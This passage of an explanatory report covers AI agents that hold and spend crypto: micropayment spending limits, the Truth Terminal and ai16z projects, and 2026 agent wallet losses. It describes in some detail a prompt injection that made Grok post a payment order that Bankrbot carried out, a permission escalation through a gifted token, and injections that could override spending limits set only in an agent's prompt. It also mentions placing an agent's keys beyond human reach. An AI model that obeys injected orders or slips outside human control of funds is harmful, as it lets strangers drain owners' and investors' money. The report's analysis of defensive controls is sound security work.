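The strictest control is a human co-signature: each payment needs two keys, one held by the agent and the other by a person. Alqithami describes such signing schemes as protection against the theft of a single key, and they also give the person a veto. But for a one-cent purchase, the person's time costs far more than the purchase. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calls this the unresolved problem, since an agent whose wallet requires approval can propose payments but cannot make them by itself.

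One compromise is to require a co-signature only above a certain amount. Another is to approve a budget instead of individual payments. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration of this approach, in which a marketing agency approved a budget and gave an agent the sample task of preparing a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments through x402 to buy social media research and eight images. Mastercard's service is not yet on sale.

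The effectiveness of a spending limit also depends on where it is set. If it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a prompt injection may persuade the agent to ignore it. Separate wallet software can reject a transaction instead of signing it, and a smart contract can block a payment, but only if the agent cannot change their settings to raise its own limit.

### How small payments become a large loss

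A cap on each payment is the easiest limit to understand, but it does very little by itself. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or roughly three times a second. The payments averaged about 0.7 cents and totalled about $92,000. The owner may have wanted every one of them, and the ledger does not show whether an AI controlled the wallet. But a cap of one dollar per payment would not have stopped a faulty agent from doing the same.

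Under such a cap, an agent can lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of payments it makes before someone stops it. The table uses a cap of one dollar per payment and assumes the wallet does not run out of money.

| Limits in force | Most it can lose in an hour | In a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per payment, with three payments a second | $10,800 | $259,200 | $7,776,000 |
| $1 per payment, and at most ten payments a minute | $600 | $14,400 | $432,000 |
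| $1 per payment, and at most $50 a day | $50 | $50 | $1,500 |
| The same limits as in the previous row, on ten wallets | $500 | $500 | $15,000 |

The cap on total daily spending does by far the most to limit losses. A cap per session works just as well, provided the agent cannot freely start new sessions. Even with such a cap, a loss of 50 dollars a day can go on for months if nobody notices it.

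Keeping little money in the wallet sets a firmer limit, but only if nobody keeps refilling it. BTC-ECHO, citing a Chainalysis study, reports that almost 90% of active x402 wallets receive more money within 30 days. Conventional monitoring may not help much either. Hodge points out that these payments are too small to trigger nearly any check based on amount and too frequent for nearly any limit on frequency, so both kinds of control, which were designed for people, fail. A person checking the payments by hand could not keep up. At five seconds each, one day's payments from the wallet that Bitquery found would take about 350 hours to check.

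### How much agents really buy

The Chainalysis study counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by October 2026, over 87% of them for ten cents or less. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* compares this with about 1,500 in mid-2025 and attributes all of the payments to AI agents. The attribution is almost certainly wrong, because any script can make an x402 payment. One person can also own both the paying and receiving wallets, and since the facilitator covers the network fee, inflating the count costs that person almost nothing.

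Ling and colleagues tried to separate real trade from other payments. They couldn't rely on the usual signs of fake trading, such as rapid, identical payments at regular intervals, because genuine agents also pay this way. Instead, they grouped wallets that appeared to be connected, for example because the same address had funded them, and checked whether money ever left the group. They covered 280 days up to June 2026, in which Base carried 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious because the money only went round in a circle or from a wallet to itself. Another 64% stayed within a group of connected wallets, so they are not evidence of customers, though some may be a wallet company's legitimate internal bookkeeping.

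That left at most $20.3 million in possible independent purchases. Only $187,861, or about $20,000 a month, demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. More recently, x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 to catalogued sellers on Base over 30 days, as of 12 October. The $187,861 and $32,900 figures are minimums, because a real seller may not be listed in the catalogue.

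Hodge also asked how many of the buyers were AI agents. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and bulk flows from one or two payers, which left about half the money. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. His tests assume that an agent pays varying prices, so they miss any agent that keeps buying the same service at a fixed price, and the true share could well be higher.

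Bitquery's much larger figure of $2.6 billion for August 2026 includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed permission as x402, and 88% of it went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Four Pillars (2026) is more optimistic, citing data from the firm Artemis that the artificial share of transactions had fallen from about 90% to the 20% range. This is close to the 21% that Ling and colleagues call fictitious, so the disagreement may be mainly about whether to count transfers between connected wallets as real.

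A small part of the market does seem to be genuine. According to a16z crypto, sales teams have agents that buy contact data for pennies per request. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took $2.50 in August, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payments that month. But 97% of the sellers that had received at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading in August. About 1,000 of the sellers that had received ten or more payments in July were still trading in August, while tens of thousands of addresses had taken fewer than ten payments and then stopped.

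### Whether agents need crypto for this

In a survey from the research group IC3, Allen and colleagues conclude that crypto has not yet been shown to have an advantage over conventional payments for agents. They see promise in its low fees and in wallets that don't need a human owner, but say its supporters have so far mostly shown that it can work. They want measurements that compare it with centralised alternatives.

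Fees are a weak argument for crypto payments at present. Prepaid credit on a card can cost a seller less per query than settling each x402 payment separately, and batching lowers the cost of x402 by keeping most of the activity off the blockchain. The Block reports that the web request at the centre of x402 can also carry payments over traditional systems, and Mastercard's service supports cards and bank accounts alongside stablecoins. If agents come to buy a great deal online, they could do so through accounts that a bank can freeze.

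Crypto has a clearer advantage when an agent's operator cannot or does not want to open an account. The agent can start buying as soon as somebody sends it a few dollars in USDC, and neither x402 nor the agent's wallet has to record who sent the money.

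## Truth Terminal and ai16z, a fortune and a fund attributed to AI

Most x402 payments are worth a few cents, but two projects from 2024 popularised the idea of an AI with a lot of money. Humans controlled the money in both, though some people called the chatbot Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, and the founder of the investment fund ai16z advertised it as led by an AI.

### A chatbot gets a grant

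Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher from New Zealand, opened a website called Infinite Backrooms in March 2024, where two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus talked to each other without end. Some of the conversations dwelt on "goatse", an obscene picture from early internet forums. Ayrey used another copy of Claude to help write a paper about religions invented by AI, with a "Goatse Gospel" as its main example. He then trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. *Truth Terminal*, a detailed reconstruction, dates the new model's first posts on X to 17 June 2024.

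It is less clear how much Ayrey left to the model. The reconstruction describes its posting as autonomous. But according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, Ayrey said that the bot wrote the posts and he filtered them before publication. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* also reports that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Agnew that he chose among branches of the model's output and had it continue from the parts that stood out. The model may well have written every word, but if Ayrey published only the drafts he found interesting, the account's personality and apparent goals partly reflect his taste.

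This is a reason to be careful with the reconstruction's claim that Truth Terminal was a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The account first mentioned goatse on 8 July, after three weeks of posting. But Ayrey had trained the model on the subject, and it was replying to a user who had just written about "deep shitposts". Ordinary training and prompting seem enough to explain the mention.

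On the same day, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), asked the bot what it would do with some money. Its plans included a film and a cryptocurrency, and he offered it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin.

MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, which gives no sources, reports that the bot made up an address when Andreessen asked where to send the money. Ayrey then created a real wallet, gave the bot access to it and corrected the post. If Andreessen had paid the invented address, the bitcoin would almost certainly have been lost, because nobody had the key. MDZ adds that the bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000.

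Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* says Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time.

### A token that somebody else made

At 10.11 pm on 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a user told it about a new token with nearly the same name, GOAT. It was a memecoin, a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Somebody had created it with Pump.fun, a website for launching such tokens on the Solana blockchain. At 1.16 the next morning, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it replied that it did.

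A widely shared post on X retold this as the story of an AI that had received 50,000 dollars to help it escape and had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth 150 million. Many readers thought the chatbot had created the token. DL News quotes Ayrey as saying that the bot "didn't actually make it" and that somebody else had made it and tagged the account. In *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) also credit an anonymous developer. Truth Terminal only promoted GOAT, but some later self-funding agents launched their own tokens.

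The correction did not hurt the price. All the GOAT in existence was worth about 225 million dollars within a week, 300 million by 22 October and about a billion at its peak. Admirers wanted to send some to the bot, so Ayrey created a Solana wallet and published its address. MDZ reports that the bot's tokens were worth 66 million dollars at the peak, and that Ayrey had not given the bot access to this wallet.

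Marino and Juels cite Truth Terminal as the most famous case of an agent using crypto. They say it received a wallet containing GOAT and raised the token's value by promoting it. If MDZ is right, the bot could promote the token but not sell or spend it, so it lacked even the automation that Allen and colleagues say a wallet provides.

Truth Terminal had more influence over buyers than control over the money. On 21 October 2024 the account briefly endorsed another token, RUSSELL, whose price rose by 30% within hours. The reconstruction's conclusion that AI can manipulate markets is too strong, because the account's owner chose what to publish and prices in this market often jump by as much for no clear reason. But people kept creating memecoins and sending some to the bot in the hope of a mention. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the bot received the tokens without asking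 and needed only an audience to attract them.

### Who owns the bot's money

Ayrey had a conflict of interest, since he decided what the bot published and owned 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said in October 2024 that he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair. He was managing the bot's wallet himself and said he would leave its tokens alone until he handed the wallet over to a trust or similar legal body.

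A less reliable account, All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, values a wallet at about $37.5 million and says that Ayrey could not withdraw money without the approval of a "Truth Terminal council". It does not say how this was enforced. A wallet that needed signatures from several people would have prevented Ayrey from moving the money alone, but a mere promise to consult the council would not.

In January 2025 Truth Terminal gained a legal body, a foundation that would manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's news roundup *Official statement from Argentina*. Ayrey and a finance committee had also sold some of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin, outside the exchanges to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the market price. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT. These precautions suggest that much of the fortune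 existed only on paper, since a holder that large could not have sold everything without driving down the price.

Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term solution and said the ultimate goal was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. According to MDZ, a non-profit called Truth Collective was managing the assets by June 2026 because no legal framework allowed the AI to own them. MDZ calls the bot a legal prisoner, but it is plainer to say that people at the non-profit look after a chatbot and some tokens. Some developers have since looked for a way round this barrier to ownership through legal companies run by AI.

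This arrangement is better than an unidentified wallet for anyone with a complaint, because a court would at least have known whom to question if an endorsement had misled buyers. Protos points out that Ayrey, as the owner, had legal duties concerning truthful advertising, the promotion of securities and dealings with sanctioned parties.

### A fund named after a venture capitalist

Two weeks after GOAT appeared, Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched a fund called ai16z. The name was a play on a16z, Andreessen's firm, and the fund's AI agent was called Marc AIndreessen. In *ai16z week1*, Walters introduced the fund as the first AI fund, led by an AI version of Andreessen. According to Coinlive, he wanted to beat the real Andreessen at what Andreessen did best.

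The fund used daos.fun, a Solana platform on which a fund's creator raises crypto from investors and gives them tokens. The creator invests the money for a set period. Investors can then redeem their tokens for a share of the assets, or sell them if the market price is higher. According to blocmates' *A beginner's guide to daos.fun*, the platform was not originally made for AI agents, and creators had to pass a screening first.

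The treasury held about $1 million in assets, but The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reports that the tokens were together worth almost $100 million after the real Andreessen mentioned the fund online. At that price, a buyer got roughly one cent of assets for each dollar and was betting the rest on the agent's future success or on finding another buyer. The tokens' value soon fell to about $50 million.

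### How advice was meant to reach the agent

The fund was supposed to draw on tips from its investors. ai16z's notes describe a "virtual Marcetplace of trust", in which the agent calculated how much it would have made by following each person's recommendations. Good tips raised a person's trust score and bad ones lowered it. The agent would also give more weight to tips from people who held more of the fund's tokens.

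Suppose one investor recommends a token that then doubles, and another recommends one that halves. The agent can update both investors' scores without spending anything, since it needs only the prices before and after. It can test its advisers for months before it risks any money on their advice.

But a good score is weak evidence of skill if accounts are free. Someone could open 1,024 accounts and have each make ten random guesses about whether a token will rise or fall. If each guess has an even chance of being right, on average one account will get all ten right, and the agent will rate its owner as an excellent adviser. The owner can then recommend an obscure token he already holds and sell it to the fund at a higher price. Giving weight to token holdings makes this trick more expensive, but it also lets a rich investor with poor judgement outweigh a good adviser with little money. Any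 tip could also contain a prompt injection.

The agent was not yet acting on the tips by itself. According to the project's notes, it "should be able to" carry out transactions without relying on humans, and it would trade autonomously in the near future. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people were doing the trading for supposedly AI-managed funds on daos.fun. In a project update of 1 November 2024, ElizaOS (2024) listed the trust scores as a roadmap milestone and said that "partners" now managed the fund's X account. The project planned to eventually move the whole agent into a secure enclave, which might have kept people from accessing its keys.

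In its first weeks, the AI's visible work was mainly conversation. Walters's software, Eliza, could write posts and replies without help, but people made the trades and designed the scoring system. They also made the decisions that later mattered most to investors, such as whether to issue more tokens.

### From 2.6 billion dollars to a settlement

According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, which summarises a lawsuit against the project, the tokens still rose to a combined value of more than 2.6 billion dollars on 2 January 2025. They lost 39% in the next eight days and 92% by March. One trader had made 39 million dollars by 11 January. In late January, a partner at a16z's crypto arm revealed that the firm had demanded a new name, and Walters renamed the project ElizaOS.

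Between October and November 2025 the project replaced its old tokens with new ones. According to the lawsuit, this raised the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, while Assodigitale's *Eliza, il fondatore dichiara morto il token* cites project documents that give an increase from 6.6 billion to 11 billion. Both accounts are consistent if each old token became six new ones, a conversion that alone would have left every holder's share unchanged. The other 4.4 billion tokens diluted those shares, so a holder with 1% of the old supply was left with 0.6% of the new one. The complaint alleges that these extra tokens went to private investors, team members and entities the defendants controlled.

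An investor named Gorka Pikabea filed the lawsuit in a federal court in New York in April 2026, on behalf of everyone who had bought the tokens. It identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses with losses. It mainly alleged that the project had advertised an autonomous fund run by an independent agent when Walters and other insiders were in control. It also alleged that Walters had denied planning a new coin in November 2024 while he was working on one, and that a wallet linked to one of the fund's partners had sold just before the announcement. The named defendants were Walters, his company Eliza Labs, another man and the DAO, but not the AI agent.

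No court ruled on the allegations. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Walters announced a settlement that gave a group of holders the remaining treasury and any other funds the project had. He called the claims ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight them. According to Assodigitale, he also denied making a profit, saying he had never sold his ai16z tokens and had drawn only a salary like the other engineers'. The foundation behind the token is closing, while the Eliza software continues without a token. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the total value of the tokens at about $305,000, roughly one eight-thousandth of the peak.

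The investors recovered something because they could sue people who were able to hand over the treasury. If the agent had been sealed in an enclave as planned, with sole control of the keys, Walters might have lost the same case but been unable to pay out of the fund.

### An idea from 2014

The idea behind ai16z is older than the Ethereum network. In May 2014, more than a year before the network started, its inventor Vitalik Buterin published an essay called *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. It sorts organisations by whether people or machines make the decisions, at the centre, and do the work, at the edges. An ordinary firm has people in both places. A factory full of robots has people at the centre and machines at the edges. In Buterin's DAO, software makes the decisions and uses its own money to reward the people it hires for tasks it cannot do. If there is automation in both places, Buterin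 classes the result as AI.

Most of today's DAOs do not meet this definition because their members vote on what to do. Buterin called such a group a decentralised organisation and reserved "autonomous" for something that in some way decides for itself. ai16z promised automation at the centre, but in its first weeks it was closer to the robot factory, because people made the decisions and software wrote the posts.

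The best-known early attempt, The DAO, raised ether worth about 150 million dollars in 2016. Investors were to vote on which projects it should fund, but before it had funded any, an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain about 3.6 million ether. The contract had followed its rules exactly, so only people could judge that something had gone wrong, and Ethereum's community later reversed the theft.

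Buterin returned to the subject in January 2024 with *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. He was most optimistic about AI as a participant in markets, such as a bot that trades on small price differences. Such a bot can be wrong without endangering the market's rules. He was much more wary of making an AI part of the rules, for example by letting a model decide whom a contract should pay. If the model is public, an attacker can practise on a copy until an input fools it, and if it is secret, nobody can check what it does.

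Marc AIndreessen was meant to be one more trader in the markets, able to go bankrupt without doing much harm to anyone else, but its judgement was also meant to determine where the fund's investors' money went.

### What an AI-run financial institution would do

A bank or an investment fund takes in money, gives the people who supplied it some kind of claim, invests or lends the money, and governs itself. Smart contracts already do part of each of these jobs.

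| Function | What code already does | What needs judgement | How ai16z did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in money | Accepts deposits from any address at any hour | Whether the customer is a criminal; whether the advertising is honest | Raised money through daos.fun, which screened fund creators |
| Issuing claims | Creates tokens in proportion to deposits and redeems them | What the assets are worth if they rarely trade | Gave investors tokens that they could redeem or sell |
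| Investing | Carries out trades and keeps to fixed proportions | What to buy, and whose advice to trust | People traded; the agent was to take over later |
| Lending | Holds collateral, charges interest and sells collateral when its price falls | Which collateral to accept; whether to lend without any | Not part of its original plan |
| Governing | Counts votes and releases money | What to propose; what to do when the rules give a bad result | People decided on the new name and the new tokens |

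Issuing claims on a fund looks like pure arithmetic. Suppose a fund has 1 million dollars in assets and 10 million tokens, so each token represents 10 cents of assets. A new investor who pays in 50,000 dollars should get 500,000 tokens. She then owns 4.8% of the tokens, which matches her share of the money in the fund.

Now suppose the treasury consists of a memecoin that would fetch only half its quoted price if the fund sold it all. The assets are really worth 500,000 dollars before she joins and 550,000 afterwards. Her share is worth about 26,000 dollars, and the earlier investors have gained the other 24,000 at her expense. The code calculated correctly, but somebody should have questioned the price it used. Truth Terminal's finance committee faced the same problem when it looked for a buyer who would not disturb the market.

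Gong proposes a similar division of work, in which the wallet enforces firm limits. Questions of meaning need different controls, including thresholds for unusual behaviour, signed logs and referral to a human. Gong adds that rules on a blockchain are easier to see and enforce but can be rigid, expensive and too public for an institution's private policies.

A wallet rule could have stopped ai16z's agent from putting more than 5% of the treasury into one token, but it would not have helped the agent judge whether a tip was honest. Investors would have been protected against the issue of new tokens only if the token's own code had fixed the supply and left nobody able to replace it.

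### A loan that sells its own collateral

Code runs lending against collateral more completely than any other financial business. In a lending pool such as Aave, savers deposit coins in a smart contract and earn interest from borrowers. The contract has no information about a borrower's income or character, so it lends only to people who deposit something worth more than the loan.

Suppose ether costs 2,000 dollars. An agent deposits 10 ether, worth 20,000 dollars, as collateral and borrows 14,000 USDC. The pool limits a debt to 80% of the value of its collateral. The agent's debt is 70% of that value, so the loan is safe for now. If ether falls below 1,750 dollars, the debt will exceed the limit, because 80% of the collateral's value will be less than 14,000 dollars.

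An oracle reports that the price of ether has dropped to 1,700 dollars. The collateral is now worth 17,000 dollars, and the debt is 82% of that. The pool's rules then allow anyone to repay up to half the debt and take collateral worth 5% more than the repayment. A trading bot repays 7,000 USDC and receives about 4.32 ether, worth 7,350 dollars. The agent is left with 5.68 ether, worth 9,650 dollars, and a debt of 7,000 dollars. The debt is back to about 73% of the collateral's value, and the liquidation has cost the agent 350 dollars.

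The bot probably sells its 4.32 ether at once to secure its profit. One such sale doesn't affect the price, but if thousands of borrowers have similar loans, their collateral is sold at the same time. This pushes the price down further and triggers sales of collateral from more cautious borrowers. It can happen without anyone panicking or making a mistake. A human lender could agree to give the borrower more time, but the contract has no rule that allows this.

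The pool depends on somebody acting quickly. If ether falls to 1,300 dollars before any bot repays, the agent's collateral is worth 13,000 dollars and its debt is still 14,000. The agent has no reason to repay, because it would spend 14,000 dollars to recover 13,000. The savers lose at least 1,000 dollars unless the pool has a reserve to cover it, and they cannot pursue the borrower if all they know is an address.

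Somebody also had to choose the 80% limit, the 5% reward, the oracle and the kinds of collateral to accept. In most pools, token holders vote on these choices, often with advice from specialist firms. An AI agent could take over that work and adjust the limits every hour. The agent would then be part of the rules, which is the arrangement Buterin worried about, and borrowers would have a strong motive to find out what makes it loosen the limits.

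The choice of collateral can matter more than any of the numbers in the example. A 12.5% fall triggers a sale there, and the ai16z token fell three times as much in the eight days after its peak. A pool that had accepted it as collateral on the same terms would have needed buyers for the seized tokens while large holders were already selling theirs.

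## Lobstar Wilde and Grok, money lost by mistake and by deception

At ai16z and in Truth Terminal's wallet, people decided when the money moved. In two losses from 2026, software moved money without anyone approving the payment first. In one, an agent miscounted its own tokens. In the other, a trading bot carried out a stranger's order because it appeared under a chatbot's name.

### An agent that lost track of its balance

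Nik Pash, a programmer at OpenAI, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a toolkit for running AI agents. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he would give it an X account and that it already had a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the agent was supposed to turn this into a million, and that Pash preferred to give agents desires rather than tell them what not to do.

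Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, and a fee from every trade. The agent often responded to people who begged from it on X by buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending them the tokens and posting a mocking comment.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the loss to a software crash. An OpenClaw agent works from a running conversation, which includes every balance it has looked up, and from files that hold lasting notes on its personality and tools. When the conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to write down anything important, then replaces the older messages with a summary. This conversation failed before that could happen, because one entry contained a tool name of more than 200 characters and the language model provider rejected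 every request that included it. Pash had to start a new conversation and told the agent to catch up by reading the old one.

The agent picked up its habit of tipping beggars from the transcript, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly 300 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, looked up its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase, and sent them.

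At the market price, 300 dollars would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the gift was more than 1,400 times too large. The agent could have avoided the mistake by also checking its balance before the purchase and subtracting that from the balance afterwards.

### What the tokens were worth

Later accounts are confused partly because the beggar asked for SOL and received LOBSTAR. In its own post, quoted by ForkLog (2026), the agent said it had meant to give four dollars and had given a quarter of a million. It probably meant four SOL, not four dollars. Pash valued the tokens at about 450,000 dollars. SolanaFloor counted 53 million tokens and valued them at 441,000 dollars.

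Like Truth Terminal's fortune, these sums existed largely on paper. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around 40,000 dollars, or nine cents per dollar of nominal value. The agent would have had the same trouble finding buyers, so it could have raised much closer to 40,000 dollars than 450,000 that day, though a patient seller might have done better. The same tokens later had a nominal value of almost 550,000 dollars.

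The mistake also made money for the agent. People traded about 42 million dollars' worth of LOBSTAR within 24 hours, and the fees helped to lift the wallet's balance above 300,000 dollars by the end of the weekend. Some traders wondered whether it was all a publicity stunt, and the ledger doesn't show whether the transfer was deliberate. An accident seems more likely, because Pash's explanation is detailed and describes an ordinary error that programmers also make, but the evidence for what the agent "thought" comes from him.

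### A wallet that came with an X account

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on X can ask it a question, and it replies in public. Bankr is a trading service whose bot, Bankrbot, trades or sends crypto for users who post instructions on X in plain language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok got one.

The money in Grok's wallet came from a memecoin. As Peaster (2025) recounts in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, a user asked Grok on 7 March 2025 to name a token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Within three days all the DRB in existence was worth 38 million dollars. Grok's wallet was registered as the token's creator and collected a share of the trading fees.

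Later that first day, another user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of those fees. In response, Bankr made its bot ignore Grok. The wallet then took in more than 600,000 dollars in fees, with nobody at xAI managing it.

On 4 May 2026 it happened again, on a larger scale. An attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which reportedly let it make a wider range of transfers through Bankr. The attacker then used a prompt injection (text that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction) to make Grok post a payment order addressed to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker 3 billion DRB. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* values the tokens at about 174,000 dollars at the time of the transfer. Other estimates range from 150,000 dollars to the 200,000 given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026).

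Bankr says that it holds neither the wallet's money nor its keys, and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Yet a post from that account was enough for Bankr's system to sign and broadcast a transfer, without the attacker stealing a private key or breaking into an account.

### When a chatbot's words count as an order

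Bankrbot treated a payment instruction posted from an account as proof that the account's owner wanted the payment. This assumption is tolerable for most people's accounts, since people generally decide what they post. But Grok's posts are replies to strangers, who can strongly influence what it writes, so anyone who could get Grok to write a payment order could spend its money.

Security engineers call a program in Bankrbot's position a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The deception was harder to spot in this case because the order passed through Grok first. Grok could see that a stranger had sent the original message, but the order Bankrbot received appeared to come from Grok.

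Grok also didn't need a goal of its own, or any awareness that it was paying someone. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) argues that a model can do ordinary work, such as answering a question, while the system around it gives the answer too much authority. Truth Terminal was in nearly the opposite position, because it could influence prices but reportedly couldn't move its own tokens.

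The membership token exposed a second weakness, since an outsider apparently raised the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift.

Bankr had known about the main weakness for fourteen months. Its developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that a rewritten version of the bot lacked the earlier rule against obeying Grok. Bankr has since restored the rule in a stricter form, but it doesn't cover other chatbots that reply to strangers. Bankr also pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X. Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI to turn that switch on.

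### Why most of the DRB money came back

The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted his X profile within minutes. But he returned 80% of the funds, worth about $139,000 on the day of the transfer. CryptoSlate found reports that he was keeping part of the rest as an informal "bug bounty", a reward companies pay people who report security flaws.

A group called the DRB Task Force rejects that description and calls the case outright theft. It says the attacker offered to return the money only after DRB's supporters had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, the money came back because somebody found out who he was. Naming North Korea did not stop the laundering after the Bybit theft, but an individual who has left traces on a social network is much easier to pressure than a state.

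It is less clear who was entitled to the money. Bankr received the returned funds and said it would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. But the community did not own the wallet, and Bankr said that it didn't either. Whoever controls Grok's X account may have had the best claim, though they had never asked for a wallet.

### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. It suspended all transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. The lowest estimate of the total is roughly 150,000 dollars, in *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users said they had lost that much from a single wallet. It adds that three addresses linked to the attacker held 440,000 dollars in crypto, some of which may have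 come from elsewhere.

Several news outlets described this as a repeat of the Grok incident, but the evidence for that is poor. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who said the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. Yu's post, which the article reproduces, cites a reply from Bankrbot itself. The chatbot might easily have described the well-known theft from earlier in the month instead of this one.

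Other details suggest stolen keys. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This advice makes sense if the attacker had copied the keys. If the bot had only obeyed a false order, a new rule for the bot would have been enough, and users could have kept their wallets. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, also saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account.

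### AIXBT and the control panel

In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth around 100,000 dollars. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions both an intruder in the bot's dashboard and malicious prompts that triggered the transfer. Both can be true, because an intruder can use the dashboard to send the agent prompts through the same channel as its operator.

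The bot's maintainer called the incident a "dashboard access hack" and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. If that is right, the bot correctly followed instructions from a control panel that an unauthorised person had accessed, whereas Bankrbot was deceived. The Block itself left open whether the event was an exploit or a scam.

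### What would have stopped the payments

The losses had different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another. The table shows how five common controls would apply to the three cases whose causes are reasonably clear.

| Control | Lobstar Wilde | Grok and Bankrbot | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of $500 per payment | Yes, if the software could put a dollar value on LOBSTAR | Yes, for the single large transfer | Yes, unless the intruder could change the cap from the dashboard |
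| Payments to approved recipients only | Yes, but it would also have ended the gifts to strangers | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder could edit the list |
| Human approval of large payments | Probably, if the person noticed the amount | Yes, but the wallet had nobody to give approval | Probably, if approval took place outside the dashboard |
| Ignoring orders posted by chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| A stronger login for the operator's dashboard | No | No | Probably |

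The condition about dollar values matters because a wallet that limits spending only in SOL or USDC may let an agent send any quantity of an obscure token. To apply a dollar cap to LOBSTAR, the wallet needs a price, and the quoted price was about eleven times what the recipient got. An inflated price is the safer error for a spending limit, since it makes the cap block transfers sooner.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses the Lobstar Wilde and Grok losses together. It proposes that operators register a cap or a list of recipients in advance. Software can then check an agent's recorded payments against that cap or list. The result is the same whether somebody tricked the agent or the agent miscounted, and nobody has to establish what a model intended. The method requires the software around the agent to record each recipient and amount.

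More capable models would prevent some losses without any of this. *Proof-Gated Signing*, a 2026 paper on checking agents' transactions before they are signed, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku on ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained a trap such as a false invoice. Opus fell for one of the six and Haiku for three. Both proposed paying into a fake bridge (a service that moves coins between blockchains), and a safety filter blocked Haiku's other two attempts. The models had been told that they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

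Even a careful model in Bankrbot's place would have had little reason to suspect the order, because it came from the account that owned the wallet. CryptoSlate recommends leaving the decision to code outside the model. That code would check the recipient, token, amount and timing before the wallet signs.

### Whether a bank would have reversed them

A bank would probably have prevented the Grok loss much earlier. It would not have opened an account for a chatbot whose owner had never applied for one, or accepted a public post as a payment order. The thief would also have needed an account to receive the money, normally in his own name.

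AIXBT's loss most resembles ordinary bank fraud, in which an intruder uses a customer's login to order payments. A bank that learned of the fraud quickly enough could try to recall the money. If the recall failed, who had to pay would depend partly on whether the customer was a consumer or a business.

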